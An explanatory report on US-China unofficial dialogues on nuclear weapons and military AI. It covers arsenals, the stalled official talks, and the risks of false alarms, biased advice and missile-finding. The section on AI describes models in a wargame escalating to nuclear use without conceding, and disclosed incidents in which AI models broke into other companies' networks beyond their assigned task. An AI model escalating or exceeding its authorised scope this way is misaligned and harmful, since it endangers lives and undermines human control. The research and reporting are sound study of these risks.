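# Track II dialogues between American and Chinese experts on AI and nuclear risk, and the effect of centralised nuclear planning in China

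## Background: unofficial talks, nuclear command and the thin official channel

Track II dialogues are closed meetings at which academics, former officials and retired officers from rival countries discuss subjects that their governments find hard to discuss themselves. The participants speak for themselves and cannot commit their governments, but they report what they learn to officials. American and Chinese experts began holding these meetings on nuclear weapons in the 2000s. Since 2019 they have also discussed military artificial intelligence (AI), including its possible use in warning of a nuclear attack or advising a leader on how to respond. Washington and Beijing have relied mostly on these meetings, without the decades of arms control treaties that Washington and Moscow had to discuss.

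### Track I, Track 1.5 and Track II

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track I talks are official talks between governments. On 6 November 2023, for example, Sun Xiaobo, head of the arms control department in China's foreign ministry, met Mallory Stewart, an American assistant secretary of state, in Washington. Each government published its own account afterwards.

Track II dialogues are unofficial talks between people who hold no government office. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences organised one from 7 to 11 July 2025 with Harvard University's Project on Managing the Atom and the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences. *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction* (Kaitlin Peach, 2026) reports that the American delegation then visited several organisations and two universities in Beijing, met staff at the US embassy there, and briefed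 two State Department offices after flying home. The participants had not negotiated anything, so any effect on policy depended on those briefings and on what the Chinese participants passed on.

Track 1.5 lies between official talks and Track II. Serving officials or military officers join non-officials, but in a private capacity. The best-known American–Chinese example is the China-US Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue, which the Pacific Forum, an American think tank, ran with the US Naval Postgraduate School. David Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, names its two Chinese partners, one affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and the other with the foreign ministry. Chinese officers who dealt with nuclear weapons attended such meetings for a time, before much of the funding ended around 2019. Santoro, who leads several of the Pacific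 Forum's dialogues, adds that definitions of the two unofficial tracks vary. The distinction is even less clear on the Chinese side, where an institute affiliated with a ministry is closer to the state than an American university is.

### The vocabulary of nuclear risk

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, sensors, communication links and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. A satellite picks up the heat of a missile launch, a ground radar confirms that something is coming, an alert reaches a command centre, a leader decides, and an order travels to the crews. This can all happen very quickly. China's new early-warning satellites can reportedly detect an incoming intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get a warning to a command centre within three to four minutes, according to a US Defense Department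 assessment cited in *World nuclear forces* (Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Analysts assume that AI's main role in NC3 so far is in support work such as maintenance and training simulators, though every nuclear state keeps these systems highly secret.

A state has a second-strike capability if it can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. Its rival then gains little by attacking first, and its own leaders do not need to launch quickly for fear of losing their weapons. When two states both have this capability, specialists call the condition mutual vulnerability. *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, explains that China has long wanted the United States to accept this condition openly. Missile defence is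 contentious because it might stop the few missiles left after an attack had destroyed most of a small arsenal. At the July 2025 dialogue, many Chinese participants raised Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Donald Trump announced that year.

China has promised since the start of its nuclear programme to use nuclear weapons only in answer to a nuclear attack, a policy called no first use. Its strategy over the same period has been minimum deterrence, which means keeping only as many weapons as it takes to deter an attack. That number is a matter of judgement, and Chinese participants told the Americans in July 2025 that the prevailing view in China was that the existing arsenal no longer sufficed. The Chinese government restated both policies in a white paper in November 2025. In *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025), the Arms Control Association judged the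 white paper to be the government's most definitive statement on nuclear weapons in some 20 years, but found that it gave only a limited view of the reasons for the build-up.

Outside analysts doubt China's promise of no first use more than they used to, mainly because of its early-warning system. The system could let China launch after detecting incoming missiles but before they land. This would be consistent with the promise if the warning were true, but a launch on a false alarm would be a first use by mistake.

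A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a notification or a hotline, that makes a rival's conduct easier to read without limiting its weapons. *From declaration to feasibility*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, gives two examples. The first is launch notification. Russia has agreements with both the United States and China to give notice before certain missile launches. The United States and China have no such agreement with each other, although China chose to notify the United States of two missile tests into the Pacific, in 2024 and 2026. The second example is the nuclear risk reduction centres that the United States and Russia run around the clock. On 11 September 2001, the United States used its centre to assure Russia that the change in the US defensive posture was not aimed at it.

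### The two arsenals

Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026 show how unequal the two forces still are.

| Warheads, January 2026 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed on missiles or at bases with operational forces | 1,770 | about 34 |
| In storage, usable after preparation | 1,930 | 586 |
| Usable stockpile | 3,700 | 620 |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 1,342 | none |
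| Total | 5,042 | 620 |

The United States has about eight times as many total warheads as China, and six times as many usable ones. The Chinese figures are less certain than the American ones because Beijing publishes no count. Analysts work from the missiles and bases they can observe and from estimates of how much plutonium and enriched uranium China has produced. The figure of 34 deployed warheads is based partly on what US officials have said in private.

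The usual projection is that China will have 1,000 warheads by 2030. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whom AP quotes in *Kremlin says Russia and US agree…* (2026), wrote that China had gone from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 and was on course to pass 1,000 by 2030. That would take about 75 new warheads a year, close to the average pace since 2020 on Rubio's figures. But SIPRI's estimate of China's stockpile rose by only 20 in 2025, so meeting the projection would require the build-up to speed up again. Even 1,000 warheads would be only about a quarter of the current American or Russian stockpile, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

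China already had more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles in January 2026 than either the United States or Russia, by Kristensen and Korda's count. Many of them are silos in three new fields. The US Defense Department believes China has loaded more than 100 missiles into these silos, but nobody has shown publicly that those missiles carry nuclear warheads.

### One round of talks in 2023

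The United States and China have never had a bilateral nuclear arms control treaty. New START, the last treaty to cap any of the large nuclear arsenals, bound only the United States and Russia and expired on 5 February 2026. Santoro writes that Washington and Beijing have never had a nuclear relationship or a dedicated official dialogue on the subject, and that contacts between their militaries have been "notoriously unreliable".

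The meeting between Sun and Stewart in November 2023 was the first of its kind since 2019, as Amber Wang reported in the South China Morning Post. The Chinese account, *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023), opens with multilateral subjects: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, cooperation among the five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises, and export controls. The State Department's statement, which Marianas Variety carried in *US says China reveals little in arms control talks*, instead stressed Washington's requests for more openness about China's forces and practical steps to reduce nuclear and space risks. The meeting ended without a specific result or a date for another. American officials thought it worthwhile simply because it took place, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control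 Talks*.

The talks did not reach a second round. On 17 July 2024 Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, announced that China would hold off on further consultations because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing regards as Chinese territory. The ministry said the sales had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" (DW, *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*, 2024). In *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (2024), Xiaodon Liang lists four packages that Washington had approved since the November meeting, worth just over $1 billion in total. They covered military electronics, F-16 parts, drones and loitering munitions, none of which had any bearing on nuclear forces.

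Limited contact has since resumed. Mint's *US, China discuss visits to nuclear sites as fears grow*, citing CNN, reports that American and Chinese officials were informally discussing visits to each other's nuclear laboratories in autumn 2026, mostly on the margins of five-power meetings, and that the Chinese side had raised the idea first. They have not agreed on anything yet. The declaration that Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin issued in November 2026 promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that it came with no timetable and no plan for arms control talks.

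### Two meanings of "strategic stability"

The American and Chinese governments both say they want strategic stability. In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tong Zhao (2024) argues that they want different things, and therefore avoids the phrase.

In the narrow Western sense, the term describes a balance of forces in which each side can retaliate whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to strike first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to race for more weapons (arms race stability). Zhao calls this "nuclear stability". Chinese leaders use the term for the health of the whole US-China relationship, which Zhao calls "political stability". To them, a stable relationship means above all that the United States accepts the legitimacy of China's political system, coexists with it peacefully and respects what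 Beijing calls its core interests.

The two meanings of "strategic stability" were in conflict in the quarrel of July 2024. After China suspended nuclear talks over American arms sales to Taiwan, Matthew Miller, the State Department spokesman, said that tying the talks to Taiwan "undermines strategic stability". This is clearly right in the narrow sense, since two nuclear powers had stopped discussing how to avoid a war neither wanted. But in the broad sense, the arms sales had undermined stability, and suspending the talks was a fair response.

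Because of this difference, the two sides also disagree about what should come first. Americans who hold the narrow view think nuclear talks are most urgent when relations are bad, and want to shield them from other disputes. According to Zhao, Chinese officials have told Washington increasingly clearly that the political relationship must settle down before nuclear issues can be taken up. To these Americans the Chinese position looks like an excuse, while to the Chinese officials it looks as if a country that is arming Taiwan is asking them for reassurance.

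After their summit in May 2026, both governments spoke of a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" but explained it differently. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, found that the Chinese account tied the phrase to core interests and put Taiwan at the centre, while the White House fact sheet left Taiwan out. Trump said the two leaders had discussed "denuclearization", but Kelsey Davenport (2026) points out in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, did not mention nuclear arms control when he presented the results.

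It is less clear which meaning Chinese experts hold. Zhao writes that many of China's nuclear specialists have largely accepted the Western one, even though their leaders never have. Santoro recalls that the Chinese experts in the dialogues defined the term far more broadly than the Americans, to include all of foreign policy. On either account, even if the experts agreed on what stability requires, the Chinese participants would still have to explain it to leaders who mean something else by the word.

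### Why China refuses numerical limits

China's stated reason is the size of its arsenal. Chinese officials argue that the United States and Russia own most of the world's nuclear weapons and so bear "special and primary responsibilities" to cut theirs first. In February 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, ruled out joining negotiations with the two at this stage, the Turkish daily Cumhuriyet reported in *Dünyanın gözü Cenevre'de*. Beijing also refuses to discuss how many weapons it has. *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (Chatham House, 2026) called this a barrier to the kind of wide-ranging agreement Trump wants. Chinese experts justified the secrecy to Santoro by saying that a small force is safer if the enemy does not know how big it is or where to find it. Beijing instead proposes that all five recognised nuclear powers promise no first use, which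 critics call unenforceable.

American officials reply that the argument is getting weaker. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that China's arsenal had "no limits, no transparency, no declarations and no controls". China still has the stronger case on warheads, and would even if it had 1,000, but not on launchers for intercontinental missiles. A limit on launchers might not constrain China much. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar cited by the European Council on Foreign Relations, thinks China would be unlikely to exceed New START's old ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it loaded every launcher it has.

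Zhao doubts that military calculations explain the build-up. He argues that Chinese leaders expect a larger arsenal to help bring the United States to accept a stable political relationship. If so, a cap would take away some of the leverage they are building. He also reports that many of China's own nuclear experts seem not to have expected the build-up, and that Xi has increasingly left them out of a policy process that has grown more secretive. Americans have been meeting these experts for two decades, but it is unclear what such meetings can achieve when very few people make China's nuclear policy.

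## How AI could make nuclear use more likely

Most of the nuclear risks researchers attribute to AI involve a human leader ordering a war. AI could give that leader a false warning or press them to respond hastily. It could also damage the systems that carry warnings and orders, or help a rival find the missiles the leader expects to survive an attack. Melanie Sisson, a Brookings Institution researcher who has discussed nuclear weapons and AI with Chinese researchers, told the New York Times in November 2026 that warnings about AI killing everyone remain abstract because a catastrophe needs a mechanism. Sisson thinks nuclear weapons are among the most likely mechanisms, according to 聯合新聞網's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, a Taiwanese account of the newspaper's report.

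AI could contribute to all three kinds of escalation that Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer distinguish in a 2025 paper for SIPRI. A state escalates deliberately when it means to, inadvertently when it crosses a rival's threshold without expecting to, and accidentally when somebody acts by mistake or without authority.

### Why a machine is unlikely to launch weapons by itself

Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, told the New York Times that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI. He added that AI will now shape all the information leaders use to decide whether to launch, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) reports. Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have said explicitly that they will keep humans in control of nuclear use, by Chernavskikh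 and Palayer's count, and the United States and China said so jointly in 2024. These are only promises, but leaders have a strong reason to keep them, because if they let software decide to launch, they would give up the power to decide against it.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that people may find a nuclear threat more credible when it is backed by an automated system, because humans have less control. A government that doubted whether its rivals took its threats seriously might therefore find automation attractive. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed, although people would still decide whether to deploy it.

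Human control is a limited safeguard because a president who approves a launch in response to a false AI-generated warning is still formally in control. At a Senate hearing in December 2025, Rose Gottemoeller, a former US under secretary of state for arms control, called the 2024 statement on human control an important step but said diplomats still had to "flesh out exactly what that means" (IANS, *US Senate sounds alarm on China’s nuclear surge, AI war risks*, 2025).

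### What AI already does in nuclear forces

Neither the US nor the Chinese government publishes a full account of AI in its nuclear forces, so Lora Saalman, a SIPRI researcher, used official documents and technical, media and industry reports. Her survey, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), covers what the three governments say about AI and which of their weapons and sensors seem to use it.

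In the United States, Saalman found signs of AI in diagnostics for command systems, in maintenance and planning for the B-52H bomber, and in management of the warhead stockpile. The national laboratories also use OpenAI's models. In China, the reports linked AI to radars and early-warning platforms, to the H-6N bomber, and to the guidance of hypersonic glide vehicles and the DF-26 missile, which can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. India's military AI had weaker links to nuclear weapons, though Saalman found signs that it is used in missile production.

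These findings do not show which country relies on AI most. The United States publishes far more than China does, so a survey of open sources will find more American examples regardless of how much each military uses AI. A report that a radar uses AI is also little evidence of how much its operators depend on it. Saalman argues for starting with such functions because they are easier to compare than official policies, which are vague and keep changing. For example, China's white paper of November 2025 called for human control over "relevant weapon systems" without specifying nuclear ones, whereas the previous year's statement had specified them.

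Procurement records show what the PLA wants to buy, though not what it has in service. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of the PLA's public requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, looking for AI in command, surveillance and targeting. Such systems also serve conventional war, so it is hard for an outsider to tell which of them have a nuclear role.

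### False alarms and the time to check them

Some Chinese experts expect AI to make early warning safer. Saalman cites a 2018 Tsinghua University report arguing that better reconnaissance gives leaders more credible information when nuclear rivals distrust each other. An academic at Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could make warning systems more reliable and misjudgement rarer. This is plausible, because software could compare satellite and radar data faster than a human crew and dismiss many false alarms within seconds.

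However, even a very accurate warning system can be wrong nearly every time it sounds, because real attacks are so rare. The numbers in the following example are invented for illustration. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is one in a million. The warning system catches 99% of attacks, and on days without an attack it gives a false alarm one day in 10,000. Over a million days there would be, on average, one attack and about 100 false alarms. When the alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is

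(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1%.

Now suppose the crew can check an alarm against other sensors. Each check is independent and confirms 99% of real attacks and 1% of false alarms. In the table, only one assumption changes at a time.

| Change to the example | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|
| No change | 1% |
| The system catches every attack | 1% |
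| False alarms fall to one day in 100,000 | 9% |
| One check confirms the alarm | about 50% |
| Two checks confirm the alarm | 99% |
| A crisis raises the chance of attack that day to one in 1,000 | 91% |

Better detection hardly helps, because the system was already catching nearly every attack. Reducing false alarms helps more, but checking alarms helps most, and checks take time. If each check takes five minutes, a leader with 15 minutes can wait for two, and launching only on alarms that pass both would mean about one mistaken launch per hundred real attacks. A leader with seven minutes has time for only one check, and a confirmed alarm is then about as likely to be false as real. A leader with 90 seconds has to act on the first alarm or ignore it, and launching on every unchecked alarm would mean about 100 mistaken launches for each real attack.

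AI could help leaders recognise a false alarm by making the checks faster, provided that they use the minutes saved to check again. It could also make the checks less reliable without anyone noticing. If one AI model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, a single flaw can produce a false alarm and then confirm it, so the second check adds little. Such flaws would be hard to find in advance because there is no data from a real large nuclear missile attack, and developers have to rely on test launches and simulations.

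The danger is greatest for a state that plans to launch on warning, before incoming missiles land. At the same Senate hearing, Marshall Billingslea, a former US arms control envoy, said China was moving to this posture and called it "a hair trigger kind of environment".

### False intelligence: the Chinese ship

The last row of the table depends on how likely leaders believe an attack to be. If the chance of attack were still one in a million but a false report convinced a leader that it had risen to one in 1,000, the leader would think an alarm was 91% likely to be real when it was only 1% likely. False intelligence can therefore cause a nuclear mistake even if it never enters a warning system.

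American commanders have already received false intelligence about China that was produced with AI. In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

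Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials looked at the report more closely and called off the operation. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

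How close this came to war is a matter of opinion. Boarding a merchant ship is far less serious than a nuclear exchange, and no nuclear forces seem to have been involved. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) stresses that the model was under direct human supervision throughout. A human asked the question, accepted the answer and sent the report, and other humans acted on it because it looked like any other intelligence report. There happened to be time for a second look, which prevented the boarding. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, officials familiar with the government's AI tools said the government has no single standard for checking what they produce.

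### Advice that biases or hurries a leader

Decision-support software gathers, ranks or interprets information for a human who makes the decision. Chernavskikh and Palayer warn that its recommendations can make a commander more likely to act when nobody can see how the system arrived at them. They also point to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement, and to operators losing skills they stop practising.

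Research on ordinary users supports the first of these worries. In January 2026, researchers at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, reported that people who use language models spend less and less time scrutinising the answers, and rely on them even when they know the answers are wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". The following month, Princeton researchers reported that flattering chatbots give users false confidence. Defense One (2026) linked both findings to military analysts. Generals have training and staffs that ordinary users lack, but they have much less time.

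Chinese military researchers are particularly concerned about speed. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, who wrote that AI and other technologies could let the United States compress its nuclear decisions "from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less". The scenario is hypothetical, and the United States has not announced any such plan. US Strategic Command, which oversees American nuclear forces, has said that it wants AI to improve its decisions, which could mean deciding sooner or having longer to think.

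Payne had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, the two sides moved at the same time. Each announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne counted how often each model crossed four nuclear thresholds.

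| Share of its games in which the model reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The second row includes wars caused by accidents that Payne built into the game. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and told only that model it was a mistake. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from these accidents, although it had already chosen an expanded nuclear campaign in one game and a final nuclear warning in the other. Gemini's 7% represents a single game, in which it chose all-out war by the fourth turn.

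No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Deadlines also seemed to make nuclear use much more likely. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

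These percentages are not reliable forecasts, because the models played leaders, whereas a real system would more likely advise one, and there were only 21 games. All the games were in English, as *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out, and laboratories have since released stronger models. But the direction of the results fits a 2024 study, cited by Payne, in which Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and that changes in the scenario strongly affected the models. An AI adviser that becomes more aggressive under a deadline would be most dangerous in a nuclear crisis, because that is when its user has the least time to question it.

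### Cyber operations that reach nuclear command

Many military systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces, which specialists call entanglement. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. Chernavskikh and Palayer describe a scenario in which a state uses AI to mount a sophisticated cyberattack on such a satellite system, perhaps only to weaken the other side's conventional defences. The victim would lose part of its ability to see incoming missiles. Not knowing whether the attacker had intended this, it might respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. For this reason, some participants in US–China dialogues want both countries to put nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems off limits to cyberattack.

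An attacker might also deliberately attack nuclear command to stop the victim from ordering retaliation. AI in military systems gives attackers further targets. They could tamper with it so that it misjudges a threat, extract secret data that reveals the location of key facilities, or disable it at a critical moment.

The third possibility is that an AI agent attacks something its operators never told it to attack. Biddle reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed incidents in which their models unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during internal tests. There is no public evidence that an AI system has ever entered a nuclear command system, which militaries guard far more closely. But the incidents show that an agent can exceed its instructions while working on an assigned task. If a government's agent broke into a rival's command network, the government would have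 to persuade the rival, during a crisis, that the break-in was an accident.

This risk has less public evidence behind it than the others. The systems involved are secret, and the argument rests on entanglement and on what AI agents have done in other settings.

### Finding the missiles

China protects some of its land-based missiles by hiding or moving them. Finding them means searching huge numbers of satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals for a few vehicles, which AI is good at. If the United States could find the launchers and strike within minutes, it might destroy most of them before they fired, and China could no longer count on its second-strike capability.

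The best evidence of how Chinese researchers see this danger comes from a New York Times article of 23 November 2026, for which Chris Buckley reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies, military and civilian, and interviewed experts and former American officials. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told Buckley that China fears an American strike as soon as any weapon leaves its hiding place or starts to move, 聯合新聞網 reports. This would be a particular problem because China keeps most of its warheads in storage and would have to move many of them in a crisis. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said such risks are a major factor in China's strategic calculations. The American lead in advanced chips adds to the worry, according to Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security.

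The review shows what Chinese researchers fear, which may differ from what American AI can do. La Nouvelle Tribune notes that the review does not show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles, let alone mobile or hidden ones, and contains no official statement from Beijing. Researchers at military institutes also have reasons to emphasise foreign threats, and their published papers may not match what China's leaders believe.

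Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment doubt that AI can make a disarming strike work. In an analysis that appeared in Bulgarian as *Може ли изкуственият интелект да промени ядреното сдържане*, they argue that even the most sophisticated AI would struggle to find a missile under a bridge or pick out a submarine from the ocean's background noise. They add that the attacker would have to destroy hundreds of targets at the same time, without error, while the defender kept adopting new countermeasures. Even an attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, independently of the others, would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all.

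This is a strong argument that no sensible American president would gamble on such a strike. It is less reassuring to Chinese planners, who have to consider what a president might believe in an extreme situation, and how many missiles would get past American defences if only a few survived. China is already spreading out its forces. It has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts and test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine in July 2026. The silos are easy to see, but an attacker who does not know which ones hold missiles has to aim at all of them. According to the New York Times, fear of American AI could also make China less willing to accept limits on its arsenal.

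### What each side fears most

When witnesses at the December 2025 hearing discussed AI, they stressed miscalculation and human control, though the hearing was mainly about the speed and scale of China's nuclear build-up. The Chinese studies that Buckley reviewed focus mainly on whether China's missiles would survive. The difference is one of emphasis, since two Chinese military institutes published an analysis in 2026 of how AI could amplify false data, and Saalman lists accountability and accidental use among the concerns of Chinese experts.

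The difference in emphasis reflects the relative size of the arsenals. American leaders have a much larger force and little reason to fear that a Chinese first strike could disarm them, so they mainly fear that AI could cause a mistake. Chinese leaders have to worry both about mistakes and about whether their forces would survive a first strike.

The two sides therefore want different things from a negotiation. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions would address the main American concern about AI but do little for the Chinese one, since an American president could make every decision personally and still use AI to find Chinese missiles. To ease the Chinese concern, the United States would have to accept limits that China could verify on surveillance it also needs for conventional war.

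Each side's fear also makes the other's worse. If Chinese leaders believe that American AI can find their missiles, they have a reason to launch on warning of an attack, before the missiles are destroyed. Americans would then have more reason to fear a Chinese false alarm and to watch China's missiles closely.

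## How a Track II dialogue works and why it suits nuclear risk

Americans and Chinese mostly discuss these fears in unofficial dialogues, which work in much the same way whatever their subject. An American organiser and a Chinese partner agree on an agenda, two delegations meet for a few days, and each tells its government what it heard.

### Organisers, money and delegates

The American organiser is usually a think tank, a university or a charity, while its Chinese partner is usually part of the Communist Party or the state, or close to them. For example, the Aspen Strategy Group began a dialogue with the Central Party School in 2013, with Xi Jinping's explicit endorsement, according to the Aspen Institute's *The U.S.-China Track II Dialogue*. A partner like this can bring military officers and officials into the talks and relay American arguments to them.

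It also gives the party control over who attends. Chinese participants need its permission to come, according to *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, a report by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving and has funded several of these dialogues. American organisers choose more freely, and look for former officials, retired officers and scientists whom people in government still listen to. Senior participants on one side help attract senior people from the other.

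Founders Pledge puts the cost of a session at $100,000 to $300,000, mostly for hotel and conference rooms and for briefings before and after. The main Track 1.5 nuclear series, the China-US Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue, falls within that range. *Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020) reports that a Pentagon agency spent about $5 million on 22 meetings between 2004 and 2019, or roughly $230,000 each. Private foundations pay for many other dialogues. Founders Pledge defends business-class flights and good hotels on the grounds that senior people expect them and that the most useful conversations happen outside the formal sessions.

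Travel has become a problem for both delegations. Yao Yunzhu, a retired PLA major general, writes in Roberts's volume that American visas became harder to get and that several Chinese participants were harassed at US airports. Americans worry about detention in China, where the authorities held two Canadians from 2018 to 2021. CSIS's *Advancing U.S.-China Coordination amid Strategic Competition*, a joint project of two Washington think tanks, recommends holding many meetings in third countries but identifies no ideal one. Singapore is much closer to China than to the United States, and Italy requires visas for Chinese visitors but not for Americans.

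### In the room

The organisers begin by announcing that everyone speaks in a private capacity and that nobody may quote anyone by name. Journalists do not attend. In the nuclear series, the two sides agreed on a short news release at the end.

These rules keep remarks out of the newspapers, but nobody expects them to keep remarks from the two governments. One person told Founders Pledge that some dialogues are "stacked with collectors" from China's Ministry of State Security. This didn't trouble a former American official who takes part in talks on AI and biological risks, who reasoned that a message travels faster if an intelligence officer writes it up.

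The first sessions usually cover how each side sees the threats it faces. Santoro and Gromoll (2020), who both took part in the series that Roberts also reviews, describe its early meetings in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*. The Chinese participants came with prepared talking points, and the two sides soon found that they were using the same words differently. To the Chinese, "deterrence" suggested blackmail, so American talk of strengthening it alarmed them. The two sides took four to five years to agree on basic concepts.

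Scenario exercises helped more than speeches. Participants split into small groups, played the two governments in an imagined crisis, and discussed their motives and moves. Santoro and Gromoll found that Chinese participants spoke more freely in these exercises. In a later review, Santoro adds that the exercises were almost the only time anyone tried to solve a problem, and that otherwise each side mostly explained its position.

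Much depends on practical details. CSIS advises using simultaneous interpretation, because pausing for a translator turns a conversation into a series of speeches. It also advises choosing moderators who will cut off attacks on the other country's leaders, and leaving plenty of time for meals and walks. The project tried this out in March 2024 at a dialogue on agriculture in Bellagio, Italy, which lasted four days instead of the usual one or two. The organisers dropped their agenda several times, mostly on the last two days, when the participants had found something better to discuss.

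Santoro and Gromoll estimate that the nuclear experts needed three to five years of meetings before they trusted each other enough to go beyond their scripts.

### Reporting home

The cycle ends when each side reports to its government. Good organisers first ask their own delegation which claims to believe. In the nuclear series, American officials helped to set priorities before each meeting and heard afterwards what had happened. Other reporting is casual, as when a retired general tells old colleagues about the trip over a beer.

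American participants assume that their Chinese counterparts report to their institutes and ministries, but they cannot see whether anyone senior reads the reports, or whether the writers leave out what their superiors would dislike.

Some organisers publish a summary. Peach, writing about the July 2025 dialogue in Shanghai, attributes views to "participants" on each side without naming any speakers. Other organisers publish no report. Outsiders can learn little from the lack of one, because a dialogue may go unreported whether it produced a sensitive proposal or nothing at all.

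### Five ways to affect policy

The least ambitious aim is to learn how the other side reasons. Once Chinese participants in the nuclear series knew the Americans, they began to mention which subjects Beijing was reviewing, and from the late 2000s they sometimes disagreed with each other in front of the Americans. The best evidence that such learning matters would be an American assessment that changed after a dialogue and later proved right, but governments keep their assessments secret. Outsiders can instead check whether participants noticed a change in Chinese policy before it became public. Participants could hardly have noticed the nuclear build-up early, since Zhao reports that many of China's own specialists seem not to have expected it.

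Officials can also use a dialogue to test an idea that they may want to disown. They suggest it to a participant, who raises it as a personal thought, and wait to hear the other side's reaction. If the reaction is bad, their government can say that it made no proposal. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former official who takes part in a dialogue on military AI, says governments have "total deniability". Showing that such a test had worked would require officials from both countries to confirm that they first heard an idea in Track II and then negotiated over it. A resemblance between an unofficial proposal and an official agreement is weaker evidence, because the officials may have had the same idea independently.

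Work on shared vocabulary is easier to trace because it leaves documents. The US National Academies and their Chinese counterparts published an English–Chinese glossary of nuclear security terms in 2008, and China later led the five recognised nuclear powers in writing an official one. Santoro mentions both but does not claim that the first caused the second. An official text that used a definition worked out in a dialogue would be better evidence of influence. A glossary also cannot settle a dispute in which both sides understand the term but want different things.

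A fourth use is to keep people in touch when officials are not meeting. Founders Pledge gives an example from summer 2020, when parts of the PLA apparently believed that an American attack in the South China Sea was imminent. A former US policymaker then at the Pentagon said that worried Chinese officials sent signals through Track II and Track 1.5 dialogues. The signals reached the Pentagon's leaders, who used the official telephone link to say that no attack was coming. This is useful evidence because it traces a warning from a dialogue to an official decision, but it rests on one anonymous source. Unofficial contacts can also fail when relations worsen. The main nuclear dialogue did not meet in Beijing in 2018 or 2019.

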